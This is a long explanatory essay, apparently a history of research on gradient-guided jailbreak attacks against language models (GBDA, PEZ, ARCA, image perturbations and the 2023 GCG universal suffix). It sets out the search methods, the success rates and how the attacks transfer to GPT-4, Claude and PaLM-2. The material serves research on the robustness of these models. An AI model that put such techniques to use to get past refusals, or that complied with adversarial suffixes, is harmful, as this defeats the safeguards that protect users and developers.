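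*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, which searches over probabilities instead of tokens. For each position in the text, it stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient as with pixels. To calculate that gradient, GBDA uses a mathematical device called the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the random choice of a single token with a smooth approximation. Once the search ends, the attacker draws real tokens from the probabilities. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the quantity it minimises as

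$$L(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi} \sim \tilde{P}_\Theta}\,\ell(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{lm}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{sim}\,\rho(x, \tilde{\pi})$$

Here $\Theta$ is the table that sets the probabilities, $\tilde{\pi}$ is a draw from them, and $\ell$ is the attack's loss. The second term penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third penalises text whose meaning differs from the original $x$. The constants $\lambda_{lm}$ and $\lambda_{sim}$ set the weights of these penalties. In 2021, a leading attack on text still included the old requirements of fluency and preserved meaning, although an attacker could switch them off.

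PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, returns to stepping through the embedding space. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) explains how it avoids the rounding problem. PEZ keeps a running position $\xi$ that can lie between tokens, but always calculates the gradient at the nearest real tokens, $\mathrm{Proj}(\xi)$. With a step size $\eta$, each update is

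$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(\xi_i)\big)$$

In the example with "cat" at 1.0 and "dog" at 2.0, the first step moves the position to 1.3, which still rounds to "cat". PEZ keeps the 1.3 and calculates the gradient at "cat" again. A second step of the same size reaches 1.6, which rounds to "dog". Small steps can add up this way, but the gradient at "cat" may still be a poor guide to what happens at "dog".

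In March 2023, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, presented a method called ARCA. They wanted developers to be able to find a model's failures before releasing it, though they acknowledged that attackers could use the same tool on released systems. ARCA searches for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together, maximising

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

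The score $\phi$ measures whether the pair shows the behaviour of interest, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic output. The second term measures how likely the model is to produce that output from that prompt, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. ARCA changes one token at a time. HotFlip and AutoPrompt estimate the effect of a swap from the gradient at the current token, but this estimate becomes less reliable for tokens further away. ARCA instead averages the gradients at 32 random tokens, then calculates the exact score for the 32 most promising replacements.

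Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and GBDA by using each to search for prompts that made a model produce specific toxic phrases of one to three tokens. All three failed more than half the time on three-token phrases. Some of those phrases may have been impossible to produce with any prompt, so the team also calculated success rates using only phrases for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. By this measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. Since the output was fixed in this test, ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt came entirely from averaging the gradients. The adjusted rates don't measure how often all three methods missed a prompt that existed.

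### Early signs of transfer between language models

Wallace and colleagues built their GPT-2 trigger on the version with 117 million parameters. When they tried it on the 345-million-parameter version, 58% of the outputs contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 63% on the smaller one. The trigger transferred well, but the two models were closely related. In their conclusion, Wallace and colleagues noted that they had only attacked models trained on the same dataset.

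Jones and colleagues also tested whether prompts transferred from GPT-2 to davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. They took 100 random three-token prompts found by ARCA, each of which made GPT-2 produce a two-token toxic comment. Half of these prompts made davinci-002 produce the same first token as GPT-2, but only 4% produced the full comment. The team read the outputs and judged 21% to be toxic.

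The 50% figure overstates transfer. Some of the prompts that ARCA found for GPT-2 were ordinary phrases, such as "winners and", which GPT-2 completed with "losers". Any competent language model would probably complete such a familiar phrase the same way. Jones and colleagues did not report how often the two models agreed on prompts that hadn't come from a search, so their test can't distinguish a shared weakness from shared knowledge of English. Szegedy and colleagues had addressed the equivalent problem for images by comparing their alterations with random noise. The March 2023 test therefore made it reasonable to expect some transfer to a commercial model, but gave little idea of how much. It also did not show whether a transferred prompt could overcome a refusal.

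### June 2023: a test on an aligned chatbot

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether these searches could break a model trained to avoid harmful output. They used ARCA and GBDA, and left out HotFlip and the trigger search because ARCA generalises and outperforms them. Their targets were toxic phrases of one to three tokens from Jones and colleagues' collection. They placed the attack in an otherwise harmless conversation and counted it as a success if the target phrase appeared anywhere in the model's reply. This rule was too generous in a few cases, such as when the model swore and then said it was joking.

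The chat format made the task harder. Jones and colleagues had controlled the tokens immediately before the model's output, but a chatbot application inserts its own marker between the user's message and the reply. Carlini and colleagues gave the attacker 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. They tested GPT-2, a version of Meta's LLaMA that could chat but had no explicit alignment, and Vicuna, an aligned chatbot based on LLaMA.

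| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat, not aligned) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (aligned) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

When the attack text came after the question, ARCA's success rate was 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, which suggests that alignment was protecting Vicuna. But ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna when the attack text came before the question, even though LLaMA had no alignment to overcome. At least some of the failures must therefore have come from the difficulty of controlling a model's output with text placed further from it.

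The choice of target may also have made the attacks look weaker than they could have been. To make the search manageable, Carlini and colleagues aimed for a toxic phrase at the start of the reply. They acknowledged that this could be harder than getting the model to produce toxic text later in the reply. Zou and colleagues later aimed for an opening in which the model agreed to the request.

### Is the model robust, or is the search weak?

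When a search fails, either no string makes the model misbehave or the search didn't find one that does. Jones and colleagues had faced the same ambiguity with the phrases that none of their methods could produce. Carlini and colleagues resolved it for the search methods by building test cases that they already knew had a solution.

They put many different short strings in front of a piece of Wikipedia text, choosing up to a million at random when there were too many to try them all, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next for each one. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it is likely to write a closing bracket if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [". The team chose as targets continuations that were possible but very rare, with a probability of one in a million. They then ran ARCA and GBDA to see whether either could find a string that produced the target,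 even if it differed from the original string.

In the test cases, the attacker could control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Because pass rates were low, the team also gave the searches up to ten times as many tokens as each case required.

| Tokens the search could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the case required | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
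| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Every failure here was a failure of the search, because brute force had already found an answer. This greatly weakens the evidence that Vicuna was robust. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a working string exists for a particular target. They run a search that finds 11.1% of the strings that exist, and it fails. The probability that a string exists is now

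$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.889}{0.5 \times 0.889 + 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

The failed search has barely changed their estimate. If the search finds 30.6% of existing strings, a failure would lower the probability that one exists to 41%. If it found 95% of them, a failure would lower that probability to about 5% and would be good evidence that the model was robust.

This calculation assumes that ARCA is about as good at finding solutions on Vicuna as on GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues built the test cases only on GPT-2, because brute force took a lot of computation. The targets were rare continuations, not harmful ones. The tests showed that ARCA and GBDA often miss solutions, but they could not show that Vicuna had any.

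### Pictures as a way around the words

The evidence that aligned models did have this weakness came from images. Some chatbots accept an image along with text. They convert the image into embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the embeddings of the words. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient from the model's reply back to the pixels.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on four open models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. They started from images of random noise and adjusted them until the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four models, with small changes to the starting image. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, with an average distortion of 0.86, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the others. In a separate example, a model that had refused to explain how to get away with murder began to give advice when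 the team added an altered image.

The Mini GPT-4 result can be compared with ARCA's text attacks on Vicuna, because Mini GPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model, with the weights unchanged. ARCA had rarely made Vicuna produce a toxic phrase, but an altered picture did so every time. Vicuna's training had therefore not removed its ability to produce harmful output, and some embeddings could still trigger it. It was still unclear whether any string of real tokens could have the same effect, since a picture can produce embeddings that lie between those of tokens.

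### How much the conjecture is worth as a forecast

From these two results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". The conjecture is in the abstract and conclusion of the paper's first version, from June 2023, so it predates the July paper. In the conclusion, they also hypothesized, more boldly, that stronger attacks will succeed against aligned models that only read text.

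They were less sure how far the image research applied, and listed as an open question whether its lessons about attacks and defences would carry over to aligned language models. People who had spent years on adversarial images, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, evidently did not think that research alone settled the question.

Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture a month later. None of the four people listed on their July paper was an author on the June paper, but the revised version of December 2023 added Carlini and Milad Nasr as co-authors. It is unclear when the two became involved. They may already have been helping with the July attack in June, in which case the conjecture partly described work in progress. The conjecture is therefore only moderate evidence that an outsider had predicted the result.

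The June 2023 paper is better evidence that an outsider could have predicted the attack. Its experiments support the conjecture regardless of what Carlini and Nasr knew privately, and anyone could read them and draw the same conclusion. But that conclusion was only about whether harmful strings existed for aligned models and whether a program could find them. To predict that the same string would work across many prompts and models, a reader would have had to rely on the 2019 triggers and the small transfer test on davinci-002, neither of which involved a model refusing a request.

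## July 2023: an automatically found suffix that works on many chatbots

Carlini and colleagues conjectured in June 2023 that a better search could break aligned chatbots, and a month later Zou and colleagues published one. Their attack has three parts: a target for the model's reply, a method for choosing the suffix's tokens, and a way to make one suffix work for many requests and several models. They wrote that very similar versions of each part already existed, and that carefully combining them made the attack reliable. Their comparisons with older methods therefore help show how much of the attack someone could have built earlier.

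### The target

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the assistant begin by agreeing and repeating the request, and let the model write the rest. They had two reasons for not targeting one particular harmful answer. A request usually has many possible answers, and the model may be much more likely to give one of the others. A particular answer also fits only one request, so it is no use for finding a universal suffix. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already used a similar trick, asking the model to start with an agreeing word. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt had studied that trick in a paper published earlier that month.

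It is important that the reply repeat the request. When Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots with altered images, fixing the first token of the reply was often enough. But in text, a search that rewards only an agreeable first word might find a suffix with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. The model would agree, but its answer would be harmless.

Zico Kolter (2023), one of the paper's authors, said in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this approach works much better than inserting a fake agreeing reply into the conversation, because the model has to produce the agreement itself.

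If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of positions the suffix occupies and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the task is to choose the suffix tokens $x_{\mathcal{I}}$ that solve

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is again the loss for the chosen opening. The request and the text that the chat application adds stay the same.

### One step of the search

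GCG represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, as HotFlip did with letters. If $e_{x_i}$ is the list for position $i$, the gradient

$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) \in \mathbb{R}^{V}$$

has one entry for every token that could go there. A strongly negative entry predicts that the loss will fall if that token replaces the current one. GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative entries at each position, draws a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss.

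Suppose the aim is to make a model begin its reply with "Good morning", and the current loss is 2.0, which means that this opening has a probability of about 14%. The gradient predicts that swap A will lower the loss by 0.9 and swap B by 0.6. When GCG tests them, the loss rises to 2.1 with A but falls to 1.5 with B, which raises the probability to about 22%. GCG chooses B and calculates a new gradient for the new string. A search that relied on the gradient alone would have chosen A. The prediction can be this wrong because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a real swap is a much larger change.

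In the main experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, and the search tested 512 swaps in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so the search tested only a tiny fraction of them. Even a single step offers 640,000 possible swaps, more than the whole run tested. The search could hardly succeed so often if working suffixes were very rare. Kolter told Metz (2023), who covered the paper for the *New York Times*, that an attacker could create as many suffixes as they wanted in a short time.

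GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in how it chooses which position to change. AutoPrompt picks a position in advance and compares replacements only there, while GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix, with the same number of evaluations per step. Zou and colleagues called the change seemingly minor but its effect surprisingly large. Kolter said in his talk that GCG was about the simplest method that uses the gradient at all, and that the team's more sophisticated attempts had not worked much better.

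### One suffix for many requests and models

To make the suffix universal, the search adds up the losses for several requests. If $x^{(j)}$ is request number $j$, $p$ is the suffix, $\|$ means that one text follows the other, and $s$ identifies the model, the search looks for

$$\min_{p} \; \sum_{s} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_{j}^{(s)}\big(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\big)$$

Each request has its own target opening, but all the requests share one suffix. Suppose two requests have losses of 2.0 and 1.0. A swap that changes them to 1.0 and 2.5 halves the first loss but raises the total from 3.0 to 3.5. A swap that lowers each loss by 0.3 reduces the total to 2.4, so the search picks that one.

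The team also limited the size of each request's gradient, so that no single request could dominate, and then added the gradients up to make the shortlists. They found it better to start with one request and add the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had built their universal image alterations in a similar way, going through the pictures one at a time.

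Adding up the losses from several models follows the same reasoning as the attack by Liu and colleagues on four image networks at once. In text, the models have to divide words into the same tokens, because otherwise the entries in their gradients refer to different swaps. The team used different sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco, which share the same tokens because both chatbots are based on LLaMA.

### Results on open models

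Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. They wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand, then used a chatbot without safety training to generate more from these examples. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and an attack succeeded only if the chatbot reproduced the string exactly. For requests, any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success.

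The team attacked two models with about seven billion weights each, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned chatbot from Meta. They also ran AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA with the same number of tokens and steps. For the first two columns of results below, they ran a separate search for each of 100 strings and each of 100 requests. For the last two, they searched for a single suffix using 25 requests, then tried it on 100 new ones.

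| Model | Search | Exact strings | Requests, a suffix for each | One suffix, 25 requests used in the search | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
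| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The last column is the evidence for universality. One suffix from GCG worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2. A chatbot had generated many of the requests from a small set of examples, so the new ones probably resembled the 25 used in the search. Even so, the suffix worked without being adjusted for each request.

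On Llama-2, suffixes made for a single request worked 56% of the time, but a suffix made for 25 requests worked on 88% of them, which is odd because finding a shared suffix looks harder. A search on one request may get stuck on a suffix that exploits some quirk of its wording, whereas a shared suffix has to rely on something more general. This is only a guess, but if it is right, searching for a universal suffix can also be a better way to find an attack for a single request.

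In July, GCG made Vicuna produce exact strings 88% of the time, whereas in June ARCA had succeeded at most 8% of the time with much shorter toxic phrases of one to three tokens. The two tests are not directly comparable, because in July's the attack text was the user's whole message. Zou and colleagues also left ARCA out of their comparison, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the search method. They thought a version of ARCA that considered every position would probably do better than GCG.

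Success on open models did not greatly surprise the team. Kolter said researchers already knew such attacks work when the attacker has the model's weights. In April 2023, Yotam Wolf and colleagues had also given a theoretical argument that if training makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't remove it, some prompts can still bring it out. Their argument supports the claim that working strings exist, but doesn't provide a way to find them.

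### How much an older method could do

When AutoPrompt aimed for the new target, an agreeing opening, and searched over 25 requests together, it produced a suffix that worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, the same rate as GCG. Anyone with Vicuna's weights could therefore have found a universal jailbreak by using this three-year-old method in the same way.

Llama-2 was harder to attack, and the improved search made a large difference. GCG's suffix worked on 84% of new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's. The two models may have differed because they learned to refuse in different ways. *AmpleGCG* (2024) suggests that Vicuna had only superficial training on ChatGPT's answers, while Meta had repeatedly attacked Llama-2 and used reinforcement learning to correct it. Still, a single string that works on 35% of new requests is a serious attack. Someone using AutoPrompt would have discovered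 that universal suffixes exist for Llama-2, but would have underestimated how well they could work.

The new target alone was not enough. PEZ and GBDA used it too, but their universal suffixes worked on at most 6% of new requests to Vicuna and 1% of those to Llama-2. Both methods search through values between real tokens, and Kolter credited much of GCG's success to avoiding this. PEZ and GBDA are more recent than AutoPrompt, so a researcher who tried only the newest methods could easily have concluded that aligned models were robust.

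The amount of computation may also have helped AutoPrompt. In July, it had the same 512 evaluations per step as GCG, whereas ARCA, as Jones and colleagues described it, calculated exact scores for only 32 replacements at a time. AutoPrompt reached 98% with this much computation and might have done worse with less.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had already jailbroken Meta's open chatbot when co-author Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, a closed model. To the team's surprise, it worked. Co-author Matt Fredrikson said that they had not set out to attack commercial systems.

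For the systematic test, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, each from 25 requests. They built two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, starting from different random choices, and the third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco. They joined the three to make a fourth, longer suffix. They then tested the suffixes with 388 new requests on five commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 (Claude Instant) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2.

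| What the team sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, plus a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
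| The three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble: at least one of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest success rate for any one suffix was 79.6% on GPT-3.5, 38.4% on Claude 1, 36.1% on PaLM-2, 34.5% on GPT-4 and 1.8% on Claude 2. GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests without any attack, so the suffix accounts for only part of its 34.5%. The other models answered few or none of the requests without an attack. Claude 2 answered none, and it complied with only about eight of the 388 requests even when the team tried all four suffixes.

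The ensemble figures are higher because each request gets up to four attempts. If the three single suffixes had failed independently on GPT-4, all three would have failed on $0.655 \times 0.709 \times 0.758 \approx 0.35$ of the requests, and at least one would have worked on the other 65%. The ensemble worked on only 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix. The suffixes therefore tended to fail on the same requests, perhaps because GPT-4 had learned to refuse some kinds of request more firmly than others. An attacker can easily try four suffixes, so the ensemble is a reasonable measure of the danger. The single-suffix rates are the better test of a forecast about whether one string would transfer.

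The team set the GPT and Claude models to give their most likely answer every time, but PaLM-2 gave eight answers to each request, which also gave the attack more chances to succeed. If each answer had a 5.4% chance of complying, at least one of the eight would comply about 36% of the time. PaLM-2's 36.1% could therefore mean that about one answer in twenty complied, or that PaLM-2 always complied with 36.1% of the requests and never with the rest. Both fit the table, so PaLM-2 may have been much more robust than GPT-4 or about equally vulnerable. In the ensemble test, PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances to comply with each request.

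The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table. It reports success rates of up to 84% for the GPT models in one place, and 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in another. The text's figure for GPT-4 is above 50%, while the table's is below.

The comparison between suffixes is also uncertain. Adding Guanaco to the search seems to have raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which would fit the lesson from images that attacks developed against several models transfer better. But the same change lowered the rate on GPT-4, and there was only one suffix of this kind, so luck could explain much of the difference. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests with many more suffixes, in which success depended heavily on the suffix as well as on the model and the request.

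Joining the suffixes together also had mixed effects. It helped greatly on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to understand the long string and asked what the user meant. A suffix can therefore fail because it confuses the model, even when the model has not recognised anything harmful.

The team also tried the suffixes on other open models, which it had not used in the search. Several complied almost every time, including some that divide text into tokens differently from Vicuna. On one of these models, Pythia-12B, the plain instruction to begin by agreeing worked just as well, so that result is little evidence that the suffixes themselves made a difference.

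These rates are for 2023 models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that suffixes built on a small open model succeeded less than 2% of the time against AI agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why did the suffixes transfer?

The people who found the transfer surprising knew the image research well. Fredrikson had co-written an early paper on attacking neural networks with Nicolas Papernot and Somesh Jha, and Kolter said that he had worked on such attacks for quite a while. Wang's lecture slides, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, begin with the adversarial images of 2013. Yet in a 2023 workshop abstract of the same title, Kolter called the transfer to closed models the most surprising part of the work. Jha, who had helped to attack the MetaMind image classifier in 2016, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer". Specialists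 in image attacks evidently did not take the transfer for granted, though this does not prove that it was unpredictable.

Zou and colleagues suggested one reason the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, so it was in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate it. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Papernot, Jha and colleagues had deliberately trained a substitute to imitate their target for the same reason. If this explanation is right, Vicuna's developers had unintentionally made a good substitute for attacking ChatGPT.

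The figures only partly support this explanation. GPT-3.5 has the highest ensemble rate by a wide margin. But the better of the two suffixes built on Vicuna alone worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 34.3% and 34.5%, and the gap is still modest after subtracting the requests each model answered without a suffix. If imitation of GPT-3.5 were the main cause, GPT-3.5 should stand out most clearly with this suffix. The explanation also does little to account for the success on PaLM-2 and Claude 1.

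The team proposed a better test: train similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether attacks on those models improved. They partly did this, using LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers. Suffixes built on these models had a higher average success rate across a group of closed models than suffixes built on the alternatives. This suggests that the choice of source model matters, but the average doesn't show whether the improvement was mainly on Claude, as the distillation explanation predicts.

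Kolter said in December 2023 that the team did not know why the suffixes transferred. He rejected similar architecture as an explanation and thought the most likely one was that all these models are pre-trained on much the same text. His suggestion extends the idea of non-robust features from images to language. It would explain why the suffixes worked on models unrelated to ChatGPT, but neither he nor the paper offered an experiment to test it against the alternatives.

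The length of the search also affected transfer. During one run on four models, the team repeatedly tested the suffix on closed models. In the first half of the run, the loss fell sharply and the success rate on the closed models rose. Later the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall, probably because the suffix was becoming too closely fitted to the models used in the search. An attacker who looked only at the loss would therefore search too long and end up with a suffix that worked less well on the closed models.

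Some of the suffixes were partly readable, unlike the noise in adversarial images. A fragment of one looked like a garbled instruction to repeat the request after a word of agreement, which is roughly the response the search was designed to produce. The search had started from a meaningless string, and the loss did not reward readable text. The team had the impression that readable fragments appeared more often when they used more requests and models, though other suffixes had much less apparent meaning.

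The readable fragments suggest an explanation for transfer that has no parallel in the image research. A suffix that works partly as an instruction could transfer because every capable chatbot understands English, whether or not the models share a hidden flaw. Jones and colleagues' test on davinci-002 had left the same possibility open. But the plain instruction to begin by agreeing worked on only 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on none to Claude or PaLM-2, so the suffixes must have done something more. The team's transfer results don't include a comparison with random strings of the same length, which would have helped to show what that was.

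Claude 2's resistance is also hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that newer models appeared more robust, which counted against the prediction that such attacks would always succeed. But they also noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to check messages with a separate filter before the model answered, and that some human editing of the conversation could get round it. The low success rate may therefore reflect the filter or a poor match with Vicuna, and not only better training. Human help also improved the results on GPT-3.5. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request and got nearly all of them to work, so the automatic suffixes had come close on many requests counted as failures in the table.

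### Why had nobody done it earlier?

On their project page, Zou and colleagues defended publication by arguing that the techniques were straightforward and that any dedicated team would have discovered them. In the paper, they tentatively offered two reasons why no team had done so. Earlier attacks on text mostly targeted classifiers, and attackers had to preserve the meaning of the original text because fooling a classifier with gibberish proves little. Zou and colleagues thought this requirement might still have influenced research on chatbots. They added that language models had only recently become capable enough for harmful answers to be worth extracting.

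The first part is true of much of the earlier work, including HotFlip's word swaps and the standard form of GBDA. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Jia and Liang had already dropped the requirement in 2017, and Wallace and colleagues in 2019. Most importantly, Carlini and colleagues let their searches use any tokens in June 2023, and their attacks on Vicuna still usually failed.

The second part is more convincing, but in addition to capability, the search needed an aligned model with public weights. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests, and ChatGPT's weights were not public. Vicuna was released only at the end of March 2023, about four months before the attack, so the attack does not seem especially late.

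The results on open models suggest a further cause that the team didn't mention in its answer. AutoPrompt had been available throughout, and it broke Vicuna almost every time when the target was an agreeing opening. The change to this target from specific toxic phrases probably explains a good part of the difference between June and July. It doesn't explain all of it, because AutoPrompt also got Vicuna to produce 25% of the exact strings, which were a stricter target than the one used in June. The larger number of evaluations and the simpler conversation may explain the rest.

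Someone in April or May 2023 could therefore have assembled the attack on open models from published parts. They would have needed to choose AutoPrompt over newer methods, borrow the agreeing opening from handwritten jailbreaks, and run the search over many requests at once. The June paper shows that an expert team could have most of these parts and still get poor results, even though each choice looks obvious now.

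Testing whether a suffix transferred took almost no further effort. In his slides, Wang summed up the procedure as attacking open models and then copying the result into public chatbots. Wallace and colleagues had described much the same plan in 2019. But the plan depended on first having a suffix that reliably broke an open aligned model. Without one, a failed attempt on ChatGPT would have revealed little about whether such attacks transfer.

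## What developers had said before July 2023 and how they responded

The companies whose chatbots the July 2023 attack broke had ready access to the research on adversarial images, because some of their own people had done it. When Szegedy and colleagues published their paper in December 2013, three of the seven authors, Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan, worked at Google, and a fourth, Rob Fergus, worked at both New York University and Facebook (now Meta). Sutskever and another author, Wojciech Zaremba, helped to found OpenAI two years later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Zaremba as the human data lead for GPT-4's reinforcement learning and alignment, the stage of training in which a model learns to refuse requests.

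People at these companies therefore had the relevant knowledge, but they may not have applied it to chatbots. The companies' publications from the time are better evidence of what they expected.

### OpenAI on adversarial examples in 2016 and 2017

Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on the 2013 paper as a student, was a research scientist at OpenAI by December 2016. Goodfellow and Papernot (2016) wrote in *Breaking things is easy* that "most machine learning algorithms fail dramatically" against even a trivial adversary. The statement is so broad that it counts for little as a forecast about chatbots.

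Two months later, the two of them and four other researchers wrote a more detailed post for OpenAI's website, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). One of the six was Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The group called adversarial examples a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on immediately, and gave evidence that it extended beyond image classifiers. *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017), by researchers from OpenAI and two universities, had described attacks on agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error. A change to the input too subtle for a person to notice could make an agent playing the video game Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved up. OpenAI had thus seen the weakness in a new kind of system, but these agents still took in images, so the result did not help anyone judge whether a search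 through words could work.

The post describes a thought experiment about gradient masking in which a developer makes a classifier output only a label, such as "airplane", and hide its probabilities, so that an attacker has no gradient to follow. Every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can find such pictures by building them on a substitute model, and OpenAI's researchers wrote that the original would "very often" misclassify them too.

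A company that keeps its chatbot's weights private is in much the same position as the developer in this example. Six years later, Matt Fredrikson drew nearly the same conclusion from the suffix attack. He told Carnegie Mellon University that people could attack a very large closed model by studying smaller open ones.

The 2017 post therefore covers three of the four claims for image classifiers: existence, automation and transfer. It leaves out universality, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already published their universal image alterations. It also does not mention language models. OpenAI did not yet have a chatbot, and readers in 2023 would have had to extend the argument to text themselves.

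### What OpenAI published about GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that its safety measures made bad behaviour harder to elicit but that "there still exist 'jailbreaks'". The accompanying system card, a document about the model's risks and OpenAI's attempts to reduce them, includes a reason to expect jailbreaks. Further training can change how a model behaves, OpenAI explained, but the underlying ability to generate harmful content remains "latent". Yotam Wolf and colleagues published a similar theoretical argument a month later.

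The example in the system card was an adversarial system message. A system message contains the developer's instructions, so an ordinary ChatGPT user could not normally write one. OpenAI also used "adversarial attacks" and "jailbreaks" as near synonyms. Its example does not suggest that "adversarial attacks" included automatic search, though a reader who knows the image research might take the term that way.

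The same report explains how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse. After training on feedback from human raters, the model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocent requests. An early version, for example, would not say where to buy cheap cigarettes. To correct both faults, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself use a written rubric to sort answers into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. OpenAI then rewarded the model in training for refusing requests for things like illicit advice and for not refusing safe requests.

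This worked well on ordinary requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These figures are averages, however, and an attacker needs only one input that works. Even at a rate of 0.73%, someone who tried 100 of those prompts at random would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one toxic reply:

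$$1 - (1 - 0.0073)^{100} \approx 0.52$$

A gradient-guided search, such as GCG, does much better than random guessing. OpenAI's researchers had explained the general problem in 2017, when they wrote that adversarial examples are hard to defend against because a model has to produce good outputs for every possible input. OpenAI did make the progress it reported in 2023, but on a different problem.

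More than 50 outside experts also attacked GPT-4 before its release, a practice known as red teaming. Their fields included long-term alignment risks, cybersecurity, biological risks and international security, and they looked for dangerous things that the model knew or could do. One tester got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home, and OpenAI collected more training data so that the released version would refuse.

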